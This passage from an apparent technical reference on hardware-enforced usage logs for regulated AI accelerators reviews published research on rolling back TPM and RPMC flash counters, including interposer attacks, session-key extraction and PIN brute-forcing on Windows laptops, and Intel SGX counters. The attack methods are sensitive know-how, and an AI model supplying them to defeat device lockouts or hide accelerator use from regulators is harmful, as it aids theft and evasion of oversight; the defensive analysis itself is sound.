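The GigaDevice chip did not leak its key, but when disturbed it sometimes returned a count lower than the real one, with a valid HMAC. The attacker couldn't choose that count, and a processor that checks every increment would require the next reading to be exactly one higher, which the attacker could produce only by luck. The researchers therefore considered the fault impractical to exploit in the computers they examined.

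An accelerator's owner would have a slightly better chance, because they can keep a copy of the log from every hour and one of those copies might match whatever count results. To prevent this, the accelerator should load the log before it reads the counter, so that the owner has to commit to one copy in advance.

### Restoring an old copy on nine computers

The first test on complete computers needed no interposer. The researchers copied the flash chip's contents, started the computer, changed the TPM's state (for example, by entering a wrong PIN) and shut the computer down. Then they wrote the old copy back to the chip and checked whether the TPM accepted it.

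| Computers | Rollback protection | Accepted the old copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Two Intel laptops (Lenovo ThinkPad T15, Framework Laptop 13) | RPMC flash | No |
| Two AMD laptops (Lenovo IdeaPad 5 Pro, HP OmniBook 3) | RPMC flash | No |
| Three other Intel computers, from 2015 to 2025 | Probably a counter in the processor's chipset or package | No |
| Two AMD desktops (Ryzen 5 3600, Ryzen 5 9600X) | None found | Yes |

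The two desktops reliably returned to the old number of failed attempts. The only equipment needed was an ordinary flash programmer, according to TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job*.

In the conference version of the study, the researchers assumed that AMD's processors had rollback protection of their own, because the IdeaPad detected the rollback and they had classified it as a computer without RPMC. They later discovered that the IdeaPad's flash chip uses the RPMC commands under the name "Authentication Flash", and they tested three more desktops. Two AMD desktops are a small sample, but they come from generations about five years apart, and no AMD computer in the revised study detected a rollback without a counter in flash.

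Intel's fallback is harder to assess. An independent researcher, Dmitry Sklyarov, has described a timer-based counter that Intel's security processor uses when the flash lacks RPMC, and the study's results fit his description. The study's only attack on that counter was to restore an old copy. Intel's documentation for small trusted programs warns that removing the computer's coin battery erases their monotonic counters unless the counters are in replay-protected flash. If the fallback also depends on the battery, an accelerator's owner could erase a similar counter by removing its battery. The accelerator would then have to stop until the regulator set a new total.

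When the other seven computers detected an old copy, they discarded it and started again with an empty TPM. Windows then asked for the BitLocker recovery key, and the old PIN no longer worked. This response works well against a thief, who loses access to the data, but it would be very harmful on an accelerator, because a dishonest owner wants the log to be empty.

### Two ways past the counter

Restoring an old copy on a computer with RPMC requires an interposer between the processor and the flash chip. Werling and colleagues removed the flash chip from two laptops and fitted their own board, which has a microcontroller that costs about $5.

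On the HP OmniBook 3, the researchers exploited a mistake in AMD's firmware. The processor sends an increment command and accepts the unauthenticated status byte as proof that the count went up, without reading the counter afterwards. For example, an attacker can copy the flash when the TPM's state and the counter both stand at 1,500. After some wrong PINs, the TPM saves a state marked 1,501, but the interposer blocks the increment and reports success. The attacker then restores the copy marked 1,500, which still matches the counter. The attack doesn't involve a secret key, so it should work with any maker's RPMC flash. The researchers expect it to work on Microsoft's Pluton firmware TPM too, because they saw the same unchecked increments there.

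Intel's firmware reads the counter after each increment, so on the Framework Laptop 13 the interposer had to forge authenticated replies. The laptop has Winbond flash, from which the researchers had already extracted the session keys. Session keys should change at every start, but Intel's firmware sends the same key data, the number 1, each time. The root key doesn't change either, so the session key stays the same and an attacker needs to extract it only once.

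Random key data would have forced the attacker to extract a new key at each start. This would slow the attack but not prevent it, because extraction takes about a second and the interposer can keep signaling to the processor that the flash chip is busy.

The researchers then used the rollbacks to guess PINs. A device read the screen, typed in the guesses, and restarted the laptop whenever the attempts ran out. Windows Hello, the Windows login system, allowed five attempts per restart, while BitLocker's startup PIN had only the TPM's own limit of 32. In both tests the researchers found the PIN after 236 attempts, which took 57 minutes for Windows Hello (not counting a pause to fix the script) and just under 7 minutes for BitLocker.

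| PIN | Longest search with the documented lockout | With the lockout the researchers observed | With rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Hello, 4 digits | 69 days | 833 days | 40 hours |
| Windows Hello, 6 digits | 19 years | 228 years | 168 days |
| BitLocker, 6 digits | 19 years | 228 years | 20 days |
| BitLocker, 8 digits | 1,903 years | 22,831 years | 6 years |

The times in the middle column are longer because both laptops cleared a failed attempt every two hours rather than every ten minutes. The last column is calculated from the measured speeds. The researchers chose the PINs themselves and started their searches close to them, so nobody has run a full search. They also changed firmware settings to slow the connection to the flash chip, because their board couldn't keep up at full speed, according to The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and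 BitLocker PINs* (2026).

These times don't apply to accelerators, but the rollbacks might be just as reliable there. With five attempts per restart, 236 attempts take 47 restarts, and the laptop accepted an old state after each one. An accelerator's owner could hide months of work with a single rollback, far fewer than a thief needs to find a PIN. The researchers have published their board designs and software, which will make the attack easier to repeat, though they warn that it isn't plug-and-play, according to The Hacker News.

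### How the makers responded

AMD has gone furthest in responding to the flaw. The researchers told AMD about the unchecked increments in February 2026, and it confirmed the flaw on 17 November, shortly after they published. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's *BitLocker PIN 防護被破 6 位數暴力破解時間 由 19 年縮至 20 天* (2026) reports that AMD rated the flaw 5.1 out of 10 and that it affects some Ryzen, Ryzen AI, Athlon and EPYC processors. EPYC is AMD's server line, so the flaw isn't limited to laptops.

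| Organisation | Response | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Confirmed that its firmware doesn't verify increments | Firmware for most affected chips planned between November 2026 and February 2027 |
| Winbond | Is evaluating the fault, possibly including a new version of the chip | No date |
| Intel | Regards the constant key data as a weakness, not a vulnerability | None announced |
| Microsoft | Rated the Windows Hello attack as moderate | Recommended minimum for Hello PINs to rise to six digits |
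| Macronix | Considers the wrap impractical to exploit | None |
| GigaDevice | Asked for details so that it could reproduce the fault | Pending |
| JEDEC | Said it would forward the proposal on overflow to its committee | None so far |

AMD's new firmware will reach users only when each computer's manufacturer releases it. It also has to block a return to older versions, for example by burning a fuse, or an attacker could reinstall the faulty firmware. The planned fix concerns the verification of RPMC increments, so it presumably won't help the two desktops, which have no RPMC counter. The researchers reported the desktop problem to AMD only in November.

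Winbond learned in January 2025 that disturbing the power affected its chips, and in April 2026 that doing so revealed the key. A firmware update can't fix the fault. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*, from late November 2026, lists replacing the flash chip as the only remedy.

Intel said in mid-November that the study showed no vulnerability in its own components, and that nobody had reproduced the attack on an Intel computer without the faulty flash. Both points are fair, and the researchers accept Intel's description of the constant key data as a weakness. But it makes little difference to a regulator which company's part failed first, because an accelerator's owner would attack the whole board.

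### Bad implementation or a bad place for a counter?

Most of the faults came from particular products or from a gap in the standard, and a new design could avoid them:

| Finding | Source of the fault | What an accelerator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counters wrap to zero | The standard leaves the case open | A counter that stops at its maximum or has 64 bits |
| Winbond chips reveal the session key | Chip design | A counter chip tested against disturbances of its power supply |
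| The GigaDevice chip returns false counts | Chip design | The same tests, and a log loaded before the counter is read |
| Intel sends constant key data | Processor firmware | New random key data at each start, generated inside the accelerator |
| AMD doesn't check increments | Processor firmware | The authenticated reading after each increment described earlier |
| Two AMD desktops have no counter | Computer design | An accelerator that won't work without its counter |

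None of these remedies removes the owner's access to the wires, so an owner can still block messages, control the counter chip's power and take the chip to a workshop for as long as necessary. The researchers similarly criticize RPMC for moving one of the most important security functions back onto the exposed bus after firmware TPMs had moved such functions off it. They suggest that Intel return to its earlier counter on computers with vulnerable flash. They recommend that AMD, which has no such fallback, keep RPMC and verify the increments.

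An accelerator's designer doesn't really have Intel's option, because large logic chips still lack suitable non-volatile memory, so the practical choice is between external chips. Discrete TPMs and secure elements seem better than RPMC flash, since their makers design them to resist tampering, and each can prove its identity with a private key that no other chip holds. The study doesn't settle this, because it didn't run the same tests on any discrete TPM. It also attacked the chips only by disturbing their power supply. Other methods, such as lasers, might have broken the Macronix chips as well.

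The best argument for RPMC is its endurance. A design could use a flash counter for frequent saves and raise a TPM counter once an hour. An owner who defeated the flash counter could then remove at most an hour of entries without also attacking the TPM. If the accelerator added each hour's work to the total in advance, removing those entries would not hide any work from the total.

Meeting a standard is weak evidence that any chip is secure. JEDEC requires increments to withstand power glitches, and Winbond's data sheet repeats the requirement almost word for word. For stronger evidence, the laboratory would have to attack the exact chip and firmware that will go on the board, along with the accelerator's firmware. AMD's mistake was a missing read command, which testing the flash chip alone would not have revealed.

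### A laptop that outlived its flash chip

During the research, a faulty supply voltage destroyed the RPMC flash chip in the Framework laptop. The researchers couldn't solder in a new chip, as they normally would, because they didn't know the old chip's root key and the Intel processor had left its setup state and wouldn't accept a different key. This made the laptop unusable. Framework, which is known for repairable computers, told them that its repair process only allowed replacing the whole board.

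It isn't clear whether Intel's firmware lacks a way to pair a new chip or Framework's repair centres just don't offer one. Either way, the refusal to accept a new chip, which left the researchers stuck, also stops a thief from fitting another flash chip with a count that suits them. Under the same policy, the failure of a cheap flash chip would mean scrapping a very expensive accelerator.

The replacement procedure described earlier, in which the accelerator burns a fuse to cancel the old pairing, could solve this with one addition for RPMC. The accelerator could derive each root key from its device secret and the number of pairing fuses it has burned:

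*R = KDF(device secret ‖ number of burned fuses)*

Burning another fuse would produce a new root key for the new flash chip. The old chip would no longer match that key, and no one would need to keep a list of keys.

RPMC is vulnerable during pairing, when it sends the root key to the flash chip unencrypted because the two chips don't yet share a secret. Intel expected pairing to happen only in a factory. If a technician paired a replacement in the owner's data centre, a recording device on the bus could capture the key, and the owner could forge every later reading. A salted TPM session avoids this by encrypting the counter's password. With RPMC flash, replacing a chip securely would require sending the accelerator to a workshop that the regulator controls, or having an inspector check the board for hidden devices and watch the pairing.

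## Intel SGX platform counters: design, speed and withdrawal

The counters in PC flash protect the computer's own firmware. Intel also offered monotonic counters to ordinary programs through its Software Guard Extensions (SGX). Their design closely resembles an accelerator paired with a counter chip. Intel later withdrew them, which left third-party software without rollback protection.

SGX lets a program run sensitive code in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor protects from all other software, including the operating system. An enclave can "seal" data before saving it to disk, encrypting it with a key that depends on both the processor and the enclave.

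Sealed data has the same weakness as a signed usage log. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) describes an enclave that enforces the balance of a bank account. The balance starts at 300, and an attacker pays 100 to one person and 200 to another, then restarts the enclave and gives it the first sealed file. The balance is 300 again, so the attacker can pay a third person with money already spent. The processor can't detect this because it keeps no record of the enclave's state between restarts.

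### How an enclave reached its counter

The counter therefore had to come from outside the processor. Intel used the management engine, a small computer with its own firmware inside the chipset. The chipset is usually a separate chip, although some products put it in the processor's package. Cen and Zhang, in *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* (2017), an Intel white paper, describe how a program raised its counter:

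1. The program's enclave sent a request to the Platform Services Enclave, which Intel supplied and which ran on the same processor.
2. The Platform Services Enclave found the counter in a database and checked the database against a hash held by the management engine.
3. It raised the counter, calculated a new hash and sent that to the management engine.
4. The management engine saved the new hash in its replay-protected storage.

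The hash is the root of a hash tree, like the one that Sarmenta and colleagues proposed for TPMs. Their version needed a new TPM command, whereas Intel did the calculations in an enclave, so the management engine had to store only one value for every program on the computer. Intel also included two random numbers in the root:

*root = H(left hash ‖ right hash ‖ pairing nonce ‖ epoch)*

The pairing nonce identifies the current pairing between the Platform Services Enclave and the management engine. The management engine chooses the epoch and replaces it whenever it detects that its storage may no longer be protected against rollback. If either number changes, the root no longer matches, and the Platform Services Enclave deletes every counter in the database.

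The Platform Services Enclave and the management engine paired through a key exchange called SIGMA, in which each side proves its identity with a signature and both derive the same secret. The enclave got its certificate from an Intel server after proving that it was up to date and running on a genuine processor. The management engine had a private key from Intel's factory. They paired only once, stored the shared secret, and used it with new nonces to set up each later session. Their messages passed through ordinary drivers and services, which could block messages but not forge them.

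| | SGX counters | Accelerator with a counter chip |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the counter | A program's enclave | The accelerator's logging firmware |
| Protects the stored value | Management engine in the chipset | Counter chip |
| Carries the messages | Software on the host computer | A direct bus |
| Pairing | Automatic, with Intel's servers online | At the factory |
| If the pairing is lost | All counters disappear and the components pair again | The accelerator stops until the regulator approves a new pairing |

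To protect the user's privacy, the management engine's signature showed only that it belonged to a large group of genuine Intel engines. This suggests that the Platform Services Enclave would have accepted a genuine engine in another computer, as in Parno's cuckoo attack. The attack wouldn't have lowered an existing counter, because a new pairing changed the nonce and so deleted the database, but losing the counter is almost as serious for a usage log.

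### Deleting every counter at once

An attacker could delete the counters without breaking SIGMA. Matetic and colleagues found that reinstalling Intel's SGX software deleted them all, as did removing the battery that powers the computer's clock. After a reinstallation, the software had to contact an Intel server before it could provide counters again.

Cen and Zhang make each program responsible for detecting that its counter has disappeared. A program can do this by sealing the counter's identifier with its data, since every new counter gets a different identifier. If the counter has disappeared, the program must refuse to continue, as an accelerator must when its counter is missing.

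Stopping suits one of Intel's intended uses, a film player whose licence limits the number of viewings, because the attacker loses access to the film. But an honest owner of an accelerator would need a way to start again, such as the replacement procedure described earlier.

Matetic and colleagues were also concerned that Intel stored the counters in the flash chip that holds the boot firmware, a passive component connected over an exposed SPI bus. Werling and colleagues later tested Intel's protection of data in such chips, but they attacked the firmware TPM, so their results don't show that anyone could lower an SGX counter.

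### How fast the counters were

Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues measured an average of 60 milliseconds per counter increment on Windows for *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*. The Linux software they used, version 1.6, did not yet have counters, so for their main test they simulated one on a Linux desktop by incrementing an ordinary variable and waiting 60 milliseconds.

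With this simulated counter, a small database handled about 12 operations a second, no matter how many clients sent requests. The counter's delay alone would have allowed almost 17 operations a second, so other work must have taken about 23 milliseconds per operation. The researchers' method, which has clients remember what they last saw, was between 96 and 2,063 times as fast when it processed requests in batches.

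Brandenburger and colleagues compare their 60 milliseconds with "about 95ms" from Strackx and Piessens. That figure seems to be the TPM timing mentioned earlier, and elsewhere in their own paper they give 95 milliseconds as the upper end of the range for TPMs. It therefore doesn't count as a second measurement of Intel's counters.

In a second measurement, Matetic and colleagues found that an increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds and a read took 60 to 140, depending on the computer model. They also reported that the counter memory became unusable after about 1.05 million writes. A program that saved every 250 milliseconds would reach that limit in three days, and one that saved every minute would reach it in two years.

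| Counter | Increment | Read | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, measured by Matetic and colleagues | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms | About 1.05 million writes |
| SGX on Windows, measured by Brandenburger and colleagues | 60 ms on average | – | – |
| Protected flash storage (eMMC), as listed by Hartono and colleagues | 20 ms | 3.8 ms | 2³² − 1 |

These speeds were a serious problem for a busy server but would hardly affect an accelerator. At the slowest times, an increment and a read together take 0.39 seconds, or about 0.01% of an hour. Over five years, 1.05 million writes allow a save every two and a half minutes, and hourly saves would use about 4% of them.

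The measurements also suggest why the counters were slow. Reading a counter took at least 60 milliseconds, even though a read shouldn't require a write to flash. If the fastest and slowest times come from the same computers, the write added only 20 to 110 milliseconds. The rest of the time was presumably spent on the path to the storage, which included a background service, a driver, and a small Java program that Intel loaded into the management engine. A stored counter can be read much faster than this, since Hartono and colleagues list a read time of 3.8 milliseconds for the protected area of an eMMC flash chip. An accelerator with a direct bus to its counter chip would avoid most of that path, but the write itself would still take time.

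Software developers had already found ways to work around the delay. The key-management service PALÆMON used an SGX counter to protect itself and kept its applications' counters in protected files. *Trust Management as a Service* reports that these file-based counters were about 100,000 times as fast as the SGX counters. However, anyone who could roll back the SGX counter could also roll back PALÆMON and all its applications.

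### How Intel withdrew the service

Servers never had the counter service because, according to an Intel support page last reviewed in August 2021, server hardware has no Platform Services Enclave. Linux desktops and laptops got the counters with version 1.8 of Intel's software, the version the 2017 white paper covers.

Sources disagree about which version of the SGX development kit ended Linux support for the counters. Jangid__Mohit_Kumar, a developer who asked about the missing counters in Intel's support forum, gave 2.8. The Intel support page and Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* both give 2.9, which is probably correct because two official pages are better evidence than a user's question. Intel's release notes for version 2.8 refer to vulnerabilities numbered in 2019, so the removal happened between 2019 and August 2021.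 Linux users therefore had the counters for about five years at most, roughly the working life this reference assumes for one accelerator.

An Intel support employee who signed as Jesus G. wrote in the forum that Intel removed the service from all platforms because SGX's biggest market was servers, and almost no servers contained the management engine. Jangid__Mohit_Kumar then asked whether the reason was market logistics rather than a security concern about the Platform Services Enclave, and the employee confirmed that it was market logistics.

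A forum reply is modest evidence of Intel's reasons, and the company would have had little to gain from announcing a security problem. But the explanation fits the fact that servers lacked the necessary hardware. Matetic and colleagues reported two weaknesses, the deletions and the exposed flash, but neither demonstrates that an attacker could lower a counter and keep using it.

The counters still worked on Windows 10 in August 2021, according to both support pages, so the employee's statement that Intel no longer supported the service "on any platform" was too broad at the time. Windows support is now ending too. Intel expects to release the last updates to the Windows versions of the SGX development kit and platform software by the end of 2026, according to the release notes for its Windows attestation software. Intel still supports SGX on Linux, but without the counters.

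To restore the counters on Linux, a developer would need both the old software and a new way to establish trust between the Platform Services Enclave and the management engine. The two can't pair unless the enclave has a certificate, and version 2.28 of Intel's Linux software no longer includes two other enclaves that it needed to obtain one.

### What dependent software had to do instead

Intel's page on alternatives suggests a remote time source and mentions that some cloud providers use a TPM for counters. The enclave would reach either one through the untrusted part of its program.

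A trusted clock is a poor replacement for a counter because it can date a sealed bank balance of 300 to Monday without showing whether the enclave sealed a lower balance on Tuesday. A clock could help an accelerator if the regulator counted all the time since the newest log entry as use, much as it would after a counter chip failed. But every hour that an honest owner kept the accelerator switched off would then count as use too.

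A TPM has a suitable counter, but Intel refers developers to two commands that read the TPM's clock. To use the counter, they would need the increment and read commands described earlier, inside an authenticated session. Intel had never built a protected path between SGX and a TPM, as its employee pointed out in the forum, so each developer had to establish which TPM to trust. With the management engine, developers could rely on Intel's certificates for this.

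*SvTPM* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) runs a virtual TPM in an enclave for each customer's virtual machine in a cloud. It can guard against rollback with either a software counter shared by all the virtual TPMs or the SGX hardware counter, and it takes its clock from the Platform Services Enclave. Anyone running it on newer Linux software would have to use the software counter and find another clock.

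Other researchers attached a separate device. Hartono and colleagues modelled theirs on a USB Armory, a computer the size of a memory stick, with a counter in its eMMC storage. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) describes enclaves with an external counter device that took about 40 milliseconds for a write and a check. The arrangement proposed for accelerators is essentially the same.

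ROTE avoids local storage altogether by spreading the counter over a group of computers. When an enclave saves new data, it sends its latest count to enclaves on the other machines and waits for enough of them to confirm it. After a restart, it asks them for the count and compares the answer with its sealed file. A group needs

*n = f + 2u + 1*

members to tolerate *f* compromised and *u* unreachable machines, so four are enough for one of each. On a local network, Matetic and colleagues measured a delay of only 1 to 2 milliseconds, and there is no flash to wear out.

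But the ROTE group keeps its counts in memory, so anyone who resets every machine to its initial state can roll back all the members together. That is difficult for an intruder when the machines belong to different organisations, but the owner of a data centre full of accelerators could do it by switching off the main power. ROTE would be useful for accelerators only if some members of the group were outside the owner's control, and a restart would then depend on outsiders again.

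None of these substitutes has become standard. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) still describes most defences as impractical because they need either counters that SGX no longer has or a trusted third party that is hard to find.

### What an accelerator would need from its supplier

A purpose-built accelerator would avoid the speed problem because it saves about once an hour and has its own connection to the counter chip. It could also avoid the immediate reason for the withdrawal, which was that Intel's counters depended on a component its main customers' computers lacked. An accelerator's maker chooses the board's components, so it can fit a counter chip to every unit.

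It is harder to stop a maker from dropping the counter later. SGX developers asked for the counters back, but Intel still found the market too small. A counter on an accelerator restricts what its buyers can do, so many of them would be glad to see it removed. If only some countries required it, the maker might also sell most of its boards without the chip, and would then have the same reason as Intel to drop it. Since customer demand won't keep the counter available, a law, an export licence or a treaty would have to require it.

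A withdrawal would also have worse consequences for accelerators than for SGX programs. A program that lost its SGX counter could keep running with weaker protection if its developer allowed it. An accelerator that fails closed would stop working once its counter chip failed and nobody could supply or pair a replacement. Its owner could refuse firmware that dropped support for the counter, but would then also miss security fixes.

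A useful commitment would therefore cover more than the chip itself:

- **Duration.** The maker would support the counter until the last accelerator retires. If it sells a model for three years and each unit works for five, that means eight years from the first sale.
- **Firmware.** No update could remove the counter or its pairing procedure. The accelerator's permanent boot code could enforce this by rejecting any firmware without the regulator's signature as well as the maker's.
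- **Servers.** Pairing would have to work if the maker shut down its own servers. The regulator should be able to run the procedure alone, with its own keys and a copy of the software.
- **Spare chips.** If 1% of 10,000 accelerators need a new counter chip each year, the site will use about 500 in five years. Storing twice that number would cost little compared with the accelerators.
- **A second design.** Spares of the same model are useless after the discovery of a flaw like the one in TROPIC01. The maker should test the accelerator with a counter chip from another supplier before it sells the first unit.

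The second design would be the most expensive item, because engineers would have to develop and test the accelerator's firmware with both chips. They could reduce the work by choosing two TPMs, which share a standard set of commands, instead of secure elements with their own commands. The regulator would still have to test each chip separately.

A contract with the maker of the counter chip would not be enough for a treaty partner, because the maker's government could ban exports of the chip. The partner's accelerators would then go out of service as their chips failed, even though everyone had followed the treaty. Before installing the accelerators, the partner would want the spare chips and pairing software stored on its own territory under seals that both sides could inspect.
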